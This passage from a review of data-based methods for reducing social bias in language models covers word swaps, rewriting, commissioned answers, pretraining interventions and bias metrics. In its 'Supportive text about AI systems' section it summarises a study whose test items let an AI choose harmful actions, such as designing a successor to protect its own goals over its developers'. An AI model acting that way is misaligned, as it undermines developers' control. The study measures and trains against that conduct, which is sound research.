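The checks also had faults. The instructions for choosing a replacement word recommend changing a Buddhist monk to a Jewish one, though Judaism has no established monastic tradition. The instructions for the final check list "The man is pregnant" as an invalid swap. This rule catches a common anatomical error, but it would also reject true sentences about transgender men, some of whom become pregnant.

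For religion and age, a developer has to choose between many swapped sentences and mostly sensible ones. Even for gender, correct swaps may not be enough to reduce bias, since models that Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on the swapped text did not consistently improve on bias tests.

### Rewriting the whole passage

Swapping one word often requires changes elsewhere in the passage, so Meta trained a model to make all the changes together. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022), 524 crowdworkers rewrote passages to change a person's gender, race or age, producing 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. In 70% of the pairs, the change was to gender. The model, which Meta calls a perturber, takes a passage, the word to change and the new identity.

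The perturber handled grammar better than two rule-based programs. Given a sentence about a woman who bent over to kiss "her friends cheek", one program wrote "him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing. The perturber correctly changed "her" to "his". On a test set, its output differed from human rewrites by an average of 5.2 words, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two programs.

A grammatical rewrite can still be false. The perturber changed a passage about Queen Victoria into a fluent account of a King Victor, who never existed. Qian and colleagues defend such inventions in general but warn against using them where facts matter, such as when training a system to detect misinformation.

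They also rewrote the training data for several language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favorable, and measured how often a model changed its answer when the perturber changed the identity of someone in the test sentence. Across four models, training on the rewritten data lowered this rate from an average of 4.3% to 3.5%. On one task with little training data, it helped none of the models and made three of them worse. Average accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Because the same perturber produced both the training data and the test, the gain may be smaller on sentences that people wrote. A model the team pretrained on rewritten text also had mixed results.

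Meta's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) gives an example in which the perturber turns "Women like to shop" into "Men like to shop" and "Nonbinary people like to shop". This weakens the link between women and shopping, but a nonbinary person would recognize nothing in the nonbinary version as drawn from their life. A swapped or rewritten sentence keeps the original writer's subject and point of view, so it can even out associations but can't supply a community's missing vocabulary or concerns.

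A newer method has a language model add detail after the swap. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender words in news commentary and had Llama 3 8B rephrase each sentence with more context. They then used the smaller model they wanted to correct to measure how uncertain each sentence's meaning was, discarded the most uncertain 30%, and fine-tuned that model on the rest.

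The table shows two of their five models. The stereotype score works like the sentence-pair score. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one.

| Model | Training text | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Swapped | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| BERT | Swapped, with context | 57.75 | 78.67 |
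| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped, with context | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping damaged the models' language ability. The added context prevented most of that damage but improved the stereotype score by only about one more point. Parihar and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same commentary without swaps, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from swapping rather than from further training on news. Their filter also removes sentences that a small model rates as ambiguous, and these may not be the false ones. The experiment covered only men and women.

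### Taking gender out

Inclusive rewriting removes the group word instead of changing it. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, searched web text for nouns that mark gender with a prefix or suffix. About four-fifths of those they kept were masculine. "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, counting singulars and plurals separately, and replaced the gendered terms in a small set of training text. In one version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters".

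They fine-tuned three models on about half a million tokens of this text. The table compares the original models with the same models after three passes of training on the version of the text that also used "they". CrowS-Pairs is the sentence-pair score for gender. On RedditBias, which uses sentences from Reddit, a negative number indicates bias against women. The last column is the proportion of hurtful completions after prompts that mention LGBTQ+ people.

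| Model | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias, gender | Hurtful completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 → 54.20 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.6% → 12.6% |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 → 51.91 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 14.2% → 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.15 → 49.04 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 5.0% → 4.1% |

RoBERTa improved on all three tests. PHI-1.5, the newest of the models, moved closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs but became clearly more biased against both women and queer people on RedditBias. GPT-2's improvement on CrowS-Pairs was small, about seven of the test's 262 pairs. Bartl and Leavy attribute the differences partly to the models' size and architecture. They did not run a control on the original wording.

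Neutral wording also doesn't correct the shortage of women in the text. Görge and colleagues counted gendered words in a larger collection rewritten the same way and found fewer for both sexes, but about 64% of those left were still male. The rewriting also removes the information that a particular person is a woman. The method suits job titles and generic statements better than biography, and it can't help a group whose members want to appear in the text by name.

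### OpenAI's 80 commissioned answers

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI tested how much a small amount of purpose-written text could change a language model's behavior (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). They chose eight sensitive subjects, including health, terrorism and injustice, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. On injustice, for example, the model should oppose harmful stereotypes about social groups. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each.

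Only ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", dealt directly with subjects the model had handled badly. The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the 80 answers. They trained control models on 100 neutral passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. All the models then answered 40 new questions three times each. Perspective API scored the answers for toxicity. Three people who didn't know which model had produced each answer rated how well it matched the intended position, from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for the largest model.

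| Subject | Original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The improvement grew with model size. The largest original model had the highest toxicity, and the largest fine-tuned model had the lowest. The control models' toxicity fell between that of the original and fine-tuned models. On 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and other skills, none of the largest model's scores fell by more than about two points.

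One test question was "Why are Muslims terrorists?" A typical answer from the original model described Islam as inherently violent. The fine-tuned model replied that the vast majority of Muslims do not engage in terrorism. Yet 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80 used in training. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on similar text from its pretraining. If so, the commissioned answers brought out respectful writing that the model had already learned, and they would do much less for a community whose writing was missing from pretraining.

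The control run is also an imperfect comparison, because the commissioned text consisted of questions and answers, like the test, but the control passages did not. Some of the difference may come from teaching the models to answer questions in a measured tone, whatever values the answers expressed. A control run on answers to only the 70 general questions would have separated this effect from the effect of the values.

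To see whether stereotypes changed, the researchers had each model complete phrases about different groups 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word. For white people, the largest model's top word changed from "Supremacist" to "Canadians". For Muslims, it changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while two of the smaller fine-tuned models produced "Isil" and "Terrorism". The researchers also reported new biases, including "Intelligence" for Jewish people and "Tomboy" for women.

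A single top word is weak evidence either way. Only the 760-million-parameter model produced "intelligence". In the largest model, the top word for Jewish people was "Ashkenazi" both before and after fine-tuning. Still, training on text that avoids insults could plausibly produce a flattering stereotype.

The commissioned answers were very different from a community's own speech. The writing guidelines ruled out the first person, personal experience, feelings and colloquialisms. The researchers based the positions on American and international human rights law but acknowledged that members of affected communities should help set positions that concern them. Nearly three-quarters of the people who rated the answers were white.

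Developers have since replaced small sets like this with much larger collections of example answers, followed by preference training. Some have also applied the idea during pretraining, as Maini and colleagues did with generated refusals and moral education. The newer methods shape a model's behavior in far more situations, but they don't necessarily involve the communities concerned any more than OpenAI's 80 answers did.

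### Text written by a language model

A language model can write supportive text cheaply and in any amount, without exposing anyone's private posts. It could also spare community members some distressing work. Those who build a test of prejudice from survey responses, for instance, spend hours reading about violence and hatred toward their own community.

In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) tried using GPT-3.5 instead of human annotators to extract the stereotypes that people had reported in the survey behind WinoQueer and in a new survey of 203 Jewish people. They prompted the model once for each stereotype that human annotators had found in a response, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

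On the LGBTQ+ survey, 38% of the model's extractions were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical repairs. The model invented a stereotype in 31% of cases and reversed the respondent's meaning in 6%. Reversals were most common for lesbians, at 29%. For example, some respondents described men catcalling them, and the model produced "Lesbians catcall others". On the Jewish survey, nearly 20% of the extractions were invented.

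The model also reduced varied responses to a few phrases. For most responses that mentioned a stereotype about queer sexuality, it wrote "are promiscuous" or "engage in promiscuous behavior". When it couldn't find a stereotype in a Jewish person's response, it often defaulted to "are greedy" or "are manipulative".

These errors changed what the finished tests measured. Felkner and colleagues scored 20 language models on the human-made and machine-made versions of each test. For anti-LGBTQ+ bias, the scores on one version accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores on the other. The figure was 73% for antisemitism and zero for stereotypes about lesbians. A developer who used the machine-made test to decide which groups needed more text could therefore choose the wrong ones.

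GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and it was asked to read testimony rather than write supportive text, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current models would do. The repetition is more relevant, because a model asked to write in a community's voice has to rely on what it already associates with that community. If its training data contained mostly outsiders' descriptions, its supportive text may be a polite version of those descriptions.

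Shao and colleagues' model also produced less varied output after training on machine-rewritten text. But neither they nor Parihar and colleagues compared machine-written text with text by members of the group, so their experiments can't show how much of a community's voice is lost when a machine writes the text.

Machine-written text is safest where voice matters least, such as in neutral sentences that use a group's name in ordinary contexts, though someone who knows the group should still check it for false claims. Where voice matters, a few paid community members could write as much text as OpenAI commissioned, which was eighty answers of at most 340 words each, or up to about 27,000 words. That could be enough to change how a large model answers questions about the group, but not to teach it a dialect it has hardly seen.

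## Adding the text during pretraining or afterwards

The main reason to add the text early is evidence from Yahia and colleagues that bias forms early in pretraining. They tracked bias across more than 780 checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training. Bias in OLMo 2 1B rose sharply early in pretraining, then stayed roughly level, even through midtraining and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters also acquired their biases early.

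The researchers then checked whether post-training had changed how models produce these preferences. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the group word in a sentence, restored the model's activity piece by piece, and measured how much of the preference for the stereotype returned. Activity copied from the post-trained version of a model restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity did. Post-training also did not consistently strengthen or weaken the preferences. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

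Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective bias correction has to happen during pretraining. But the later stages they tracked used the models' standard training data, not text chosen to change how a model treats a particular group. Their results show that bias doesn't fade by itself, but not whether targeted text could shift it late in training.

### What differed between the 25 data recipes

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 data mixes that differed in which web corpora they included, which sources they left out, how strictly they were filtered for quality, and how two of the corpora were combined.

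The effects were inconsistent. Leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

Chance also had a large effect on scores for some types of bias. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by about 4 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. If a developer adds text about one group, trains a single model and sees a ten-point improvement, that improvement could therefore be due to chance.

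Changing the general makeup of a corpus is evidently a poor way to correct a particular stereotype. Experiments that change the text about a particular group have had clearer results.

### Swapping gender words during pretraining

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the computing time needed for such experiments by using a small masked model and a corpus of about 100 million words. Each pretraining run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Male words were twice as common as female ones in this corpus.

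The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. In a control run, they added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. The swapped copies clearly curbed the growth of bias, measured by the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, while the duplicates curbed it only slightly. Both additions slowed language learning by about the same amount, although the model trained on swapped copies nearly caught up with longer training. Repeating the run with four random seeds gave similar results, so the smaller growth in bias seems to be due mostly to the content of the added sentences, not the extra volume.

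Trhlik and colleagues also reduced bias significantly by deleting the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labeled toxic or hateful. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences damaged language ability equally but reduced bias less. This weakens the case for leaving all the hostile text in place, at least for a small model. The researchers did not test combining this deletion with adding swapped sentences.

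A far smaller change can measurably affect a larger model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two people a pronoun referred to, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype about a profession and sentences that contradict it.

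Researchers took OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining and found the upcoming training documents that mentioned the professions being studied. They swapped the stereotyped pronouns in those documents and trained the models on the altered text.

| Model | Bias targeted | Training steps repeated | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Pro-male | 500 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
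| OLMo 2 1B | Pro-female | 500 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Pro-male | 150 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Pro-female | 150 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The accuracy gap narrowed in all four cases, and it narrowed more in the 1B model. Because the researchers tested only sentence pairs on which the model had shown bias, some of the gap would probably have closed by chance. They allowed for this by comparing the results with repeated runs on the unaltered documents. The samples were small, with only 18 sentence pairs for pro-female bias in the 7B model.

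Nadkarni and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the model trained on the altered stretch of text, so the experiment can't show whether it would last through the rest of pretraining. Their related test on facts suggests that earlier training text matters too. They removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would normally have learned it. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve.

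### Supportive text about AI systems

Two experiments from 2026 tested models again after further training to see how long the effect of supportive text lasts, which the experiments with LGBTQ+ tweets and news did not do. Neither 2026 experiment concerns a human community. One added favorable text about AI systems, and the other added text encouraging compassion for animals.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model might learn to misbehave from training on text about misbehaving AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the text at both stages was machine-written documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

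The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with one acceptable and one harmful action. In one question, an AI designing its successor could either make the successor follow the developers' goals or protect its own goals. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would generalize to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before post-training.

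| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding favorable text worked much better than filtering. The documents about misbehaving AI were a control because there were as many of them and they took the same forms. The improvement therefore came from the content of the favorable documents, not from machine-written text in general.

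All the models then received the same post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on favorable documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect persisted through far more later training than most developers outside large companies could afford.

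Adding the text late worked almost as well as adding it throughout. One model was trained on favorable documents only in the last 1% of its training before post-training, using 500 million tokens of them mixed with an equal amount of general text. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many favorable documents throughout. Each model was trained only once, so the two-point difference could be chance. Adding the documents late also did less damage to other skills. Average accuracy on seven ability tests was 49% without the favorable documents, 47% with them added late and 45% with them added throughout.

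This may not carry over to text about people. The documents described how AI assistants behave, and the models then answered as AI assistants. It may be easier to train a model to take on a role described in its training data than to change its associations with a group of people.

### Compassionate text about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closer to that problem because their documents were mainly meant to change how a model treats others. They further trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents presenting concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions and, for comparison, another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and had a language model grade the copies' answers to 26 questions about animal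 welfare.

| Unrelated examples added afterward | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The comparison between formats is uneven because the documents provided about 27 times as many training tokens. The 29-point decline in the first column matters more here, and it took only 2,500 unrelated examples to cause it.

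In a control run, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same method to produce documents about urban density. The model trained on those scored 44.8% on the animal questions, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the animal documents. If a model scores roughly 45% without any animal text, most of the original gain had disappeared after 2,500 unrelated examples. However, the animal documents also raised scores on a test of compassion toward humans, even though they never mentioned humans, and the difference from the urban-density model remained after instruction tuning.

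Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary instruction tuning also greatly lowered the compassion score when they ran an experiment on the base model, the version before post-training. The amount of text may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, one-hundredth of the smallest amount that Tice and colleagues used. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of additional weights, which later training may override more easily.

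Their method of writing the documents would be hard to justify if the documents were about a human community. They used a template to combine randomly chosen institutions with ready-made research findings in favor of animal welfare, and found appeals to authority especially effective. Invented studies praising a minority would be false and could embarrass the people they were meant to help.

### Training on preferred answers

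Post-training data is mostly questions and answers, so developers intervening at this stage usually add examples of good answers instead of ordinary prose. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training on such examples against changing only the prompt. Some questions in its main test described two people without giving enough information to choose between them. One asked who was productive, a person who jogs after work or a person who uses a wheelchair.

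The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype. The table shows four of the six trained models. "Example answers" means fine-tuning on answers that contradict a stereotype, and "preference training" also shows the model a stereotyped answer, marked as worse.

| Model | Original | Example answers | Preference training | Average of four prompting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 78.4 |
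| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 80.8 |

Example answers had almost no effect on three of these models and made the fourth worse. They worked better on a second test with longer conversations, where five of the six models improved by 2 to 7 points. Prompting was usually more effective than either kind of training. One successful method was to tell the model to think step by step about avoiding bias.

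The scoring does not detect overcorrection. The correct answer to the wheelchair question is that there is no way to know, but "the person who uses a wheelchair" also counts as unbiased. A model that always favored the disadvantaged group would get a perfect score, and one that picked a person at random would get about 50.

Xu and colleagues also tested how many types of bias the training data has to cover. Preference training on gender examples alone worked about as well as preference training on all the available types. Fine-tuning on example answers, however, generalized best when the data covered every type. A developer using example answers should therefore include every group that needs help, because a correction for one group may not spread to the others.

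### How often a group appears and what it is associated with

An older experiment with images helps explain why timing seems to matter in some cases but not in others. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. They separated two kinds of imbalance:

- Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and its target share. If men appear in 80% of images and the target is 50%, the bias is 0.3.
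- Association bias is the difference in how often something appears with one group and with another. If 12% of images of men show a pilot but only 2% of images of women do, the bias is 0.1.

Adding more images of women with the same proportion of pilots among them would correct the representation bias but leave the association bias at 0.1. Supportive text about a group usually changes both biases, because it adds mentions of the group and lowers the proportion that are hostile.

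Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained each model on a billion pairs of images and captions. They balanced the data by removing about 10% of the examples, and varied whether a model trained on the balanced version first or last. The most recent data largely determined representation bias, even when it made up only the last 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, and the timing made little difference.

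Stereotypes are associations, so this result suggests that text has no special effect just because it comes early in training. Text added from the beginning may work better only because the model trains on it for longer. Giving the model balanced data only at the start was also a poor choice, because its representation bias followed the data that came afterward. The experiment covered only gender and occupations, in a model that doesn't write text.

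### Why fine-tuning can still change the scores

Yahia and colleagues found that bias stays level through most of pretraining, which is compatible with the large changes in WinoQueer scores after fine-tuning. Bias probably stays level because the model keeps training on text with much the same associations. A fine-tuning set that is almost entirely about LGBTQ+ subjects has different associations.

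For older models, such a set is also large compared with the amount of LGBTQ+ text in their original training data. Trhlik and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ words made up 0.022% of a close reconstruction of BERT's training corpus, or about 660,000 of its 3 billion tokens. The 4.3 million tweets that Felkner and colleagues collected probably contained several times as many, although BERT was trained on its original corpus repeatedly.

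The amount of text can't explain the results for newer models. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which at the same rate would include over 3 billion LGBTQ+ words. Yet Menke and Hagendorff lowered its average scores by 16 and 27 points with only 3.1 million sentences of news. They tested the model right after fine-tuning it on the news, before any further training. The animal documents also produced a large gain right after training on them, but most of it disappeared after a little ordinary training.

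A large change in a score after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that text added late in training can affect a model, but not that the effect will last. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that it can last if there is enough text and post-training follows. Nobody has yet shown this for text about a human community.

### Options for developers who can't pretrain

A developer who can't afford pretraining should start from a base model if one is available. The best-supported plan is to continue its prediction training on an even mix of supportive and general text, then do the instruction and preference training. The developer should test for bias after the last stage, because an earlier score may not describe the model people will use.

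Getting enough text will be a problem for most communities. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of favorable documents late in training. Felkner and colleagues' 4.1 million sentences would come to only about 80 million words, assuming 20 words each. That is far more than the 5 million tokens of animal text whose effect mostly faded, but neither experiment tested an amount in that range.

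A developer who has only a finished assistant should add the supportive text as late as possible, mixed with ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other skills. The developer would need to test the model again after every later update and perhaps repeat the training. Given the results in BiasFreeBench, preference training is worth trying before training on example answers alone.

A developer who can't train the model can still change its instructions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this often reduced stereotyped answers more than training did, and it requires no text from the community. But it leaves the model's underlying associations in place, and it can't teach the model a community's vocabulary or dialect.

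## Testing whether the added text caused the improvement

Almost any further training can shift a model's bias score, so testing a model only before and after it trains on supportive text can't show whether the text's content caused the change.

### Three models to compare

To find out, a developer needs three versions of the same model: the original, a copy trained on ordinary text, and a copy trained on the rebalanced text. Two subtractions then divide up the change:

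effect of further training = score with ordinary text − original score

effect of the added content = score with rebalanced text − score with ordinary text

Jigsaw used random Wikipedia passages as its ordinary-text control, and OpenAI used neutral passages for GPT-3. Most fine-tuning experiments lack such a control. Görge and colleagues point out that earlier work on debiased text usually compared the resulting model only with the original.

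The ordinary text used as a control should resemble the supportive text in everything but content. For tweets by LGBTQ+ people, a good control would be the same number of tweets from the same dates on unrelated subjects. Encyclopedia articles would be a poor control, because any difference in the results could come from the style of the tweets rather than their content.

### What swapped text did to three recent models

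Görge and colleagues made this comparison for gender, using Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the plain and checked versions of their swapped text. For the control, they trained copies on a similar amount of unaltered text from the same collection, using only sentences that mention gender. They trained another set of copies on Bartl and Leavy's gender-neutral rewriting.

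The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Negative RedditBias scores again mean bias against women. HONEST measures how often the model completes a sentence about a group in a hurtful way. The BBQ score measures how far the model's answers lean toward stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, and zero is neutral.

| Training text | RedditBias | CrowS-Pairs | HONEST | BBQ |
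|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | −4.75 | 64.1 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary | −1.16 | 60.3 | 0.124 | 0.016 |
| Gender-neutral | −1.47 | 64.1 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| Plain swaps | −1.41 | 63.1 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
| Checked swaps | −1.55 | 62.5 | 0.121 | 0.077 |

All four scores improved between the first and last rows, but that doesn't show that the checked swaps worked. Ordinary text improved the RedditBias score by 3.59, and the checked swaps then made it worse by 0.39, though that second difference is probably noise. The RedditBias score is a t-value, and values between about −2 and 2 are compatible with no bias, so the test can't reliably rank the four trained copies.

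Ordinary text also gave the best scores on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. Swapped text did better only on HONEST, by a small margin. Ordinary text produced better RedditBias scores than either kind of swapped text in the two smaller models too.

Görge and colleagues then tried a simpler test of their own. Each model completed 20 openings, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times each. Half the openings named stereotypically female jobs and half named stereotypically male ones. Software counted the gendered words in the completions and measured how far the male or female share was from one half. A skew of 0.290 toward men means about 79% of the gendered words were male.

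The last column below is the female share for female jobs minus the female share for male jobs. It would be zero if the job made no difference to the gender of the words.

| Training text | Skew, male jobs | Skew, female jobs | Gap between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.290 male | 0.211 female | 50 points |
| Ordinary | 0.304 male | 0.100 female | 40 points |
| Gender-neutral | 0.269 male | 0.054 female | 32 points |
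| Plain swaps | 0.138 female | 0.349 female | 21 points |
| Checked swaps | 0.026 male | 0.245 female | 27 points |

On this test, the content of the added text did matter. For male jobs, the checked swaps almost eliminated the skew, while ordinary text left it about the same. For female jobs, ordinary text halved the skew, while the checked swaps made it slightly worse than in the original model. All the swaps were from male to female, and the model wrote more female words about every kind of job.

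Writing more female words everywhere would not by itself weaken a stereotype. But the gap between jobs was 27 points with checked swaps and 40 with ordinary text, so the swaps also seem to have weakened the link between gender and occupation. Swapped text produced a smaller gap in both smaller models too, although the smallest wrote so many female words that there was little room for a gap.

The swaps alone may not explain this result, because Görge and colleagues first deleted 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences. Training another copy on text with only the deletions would have shown how much they contributed. The researchers also used a fixed random seed and LoRA, and full training could give different results. They suspect that 18.7 million tokens were too few to override what the models had learned in pretraining.

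Fine-tuning also reduced general ability. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% before fine-tuning and between 53.6% and 54.9% after. The copy trained on ordinary text had the lowest score, so the swaps didn't cause the loss. Llama 3.2 1B lost about three points, and the smallest model lost almost nothing.

### What a sentence-pair score leaves out

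These tests give different results partly because they measure different things. CrowS-Pairs doesn't assess the text a model writes, which also depends on the prompt and on all the other words the model could have chosen.

A single pair of sentences can mislead even about the association it is meant to measure. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. Its figures are average log-probabilities per token, and a figure closer to zero means the phrase is more likely under the model.

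| Group | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

Judged by the first phrase alone, the model associates girls with being good at math. Judged by the second alone, it associates them with being bad at math. It apparently finds both phrases likelier after "girls", whatever they mean. Subtracting one difference from the other removes this general preference:

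−0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

The positive result means that the model associates "good at math" more with boys, relative to "bad at math". Stepanova and colleagues found such contradictions in 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested, depending on the model and language.

Adding a second pair would help address the earlier doubt about the WinoQueer results, that training may have made many phrases more likely after words such as "straight". If so, "Heterosexual people are virtuous" would become more likely along with "Heterosexual people are sinful", and the subtraction would cancel much of the change. The improved measure still depends on wording. When Stepanova and colleagues ranked stereotypes by strength using two random halves of their paraphrases, the rankings correlated at only 0.62 to 0.68 on average.

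### Testing the WinoQueer models again

In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) tested nine of the WinoQueer models in another way. They trained the original, news and Twitter versions of each to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested them on the same stereotypes. One question was whether "James is queer" implies "James is a danger to children". The right answer to every question is that the first sentence gives no information about the second.

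The new score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates the stereotype as more likely to follow from the LGBTQ+ identity than from the majority identity. The table averages the published scores for the nine models.

| Training text | Sentence-pair score | Inference score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 67.1 | 63.4 |
| News | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| Tweets | 48.0 | 61.9 |

The improvement almost disappeared under the new measure. Some models still improved, such as the smaller uncased BERT, whose score went from 62.5 to 51.4 after training on tweets. Others, such as GPT-2 Medium, got worse. Its score rose from 59.9 to 72.4, although its sentence-pair score had fallen from 55.8 to 38.7.

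The original gains may still have been real. The models learned the inference task from about 400,000 examples after training on news or tweets, and that later training may have undone some of the effect. The inference score is also unreliable. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of calculating it, and only five of the 28 pairs agreed even moderately well.

Felkner and colleagues also found a weakness in the sentence-pair score. Knowing whether a test sentence used the word "straight" helped predict the result as much as knowing whether the model had trained on tweets. This fits the suspicion that some of the original gain came from the names of majority groups. The inference test also picked up stereotypes that had looked corrected on the sentence pairs, especially those about drug use and being unnatural. They recommend using both measures, along with tests of the finished application.

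### From internal scores to behavior in use

Researchers noticed the gap between internal scores and behavior in older systems, which represented each word as a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. A common test, WEAT, measures whether the embeddings for female words are closer to those for "family" than to those for "career". Many researchers assumed that lowering the WEAT score would make applications fairer.

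In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them, across hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the proportions of stereotyped sentences in the training text or by adjusting the embeddings' values after training. They then used the embeddings in programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to.

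The WEAT score and the program's bias were moderately correlated for pronouns with one type of embedding, but not with the other. For hate speech, they were not correlated overall in either language. In English, the correlation with the share of hate speech detected was positive when the researchers adjusted the numbers and negative when they changed the training text.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the internal and application tests often measured different biases. One might concern boys and math while the other concerned men and medicine. When they drew the words for the internal test from the application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others. An internal score can therefore be useful if it closely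 matches the harm in question, but a developer has to confirm the match for each use.

Newer models show a similar gap. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven chat models on simple tests of gender and occupation and on bias in the bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises they wrote. The least biased model on the simple tests was the least biased in the longer writing only as often as expected by chance. In related work from Nepal, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted bias in the sentences it completed.

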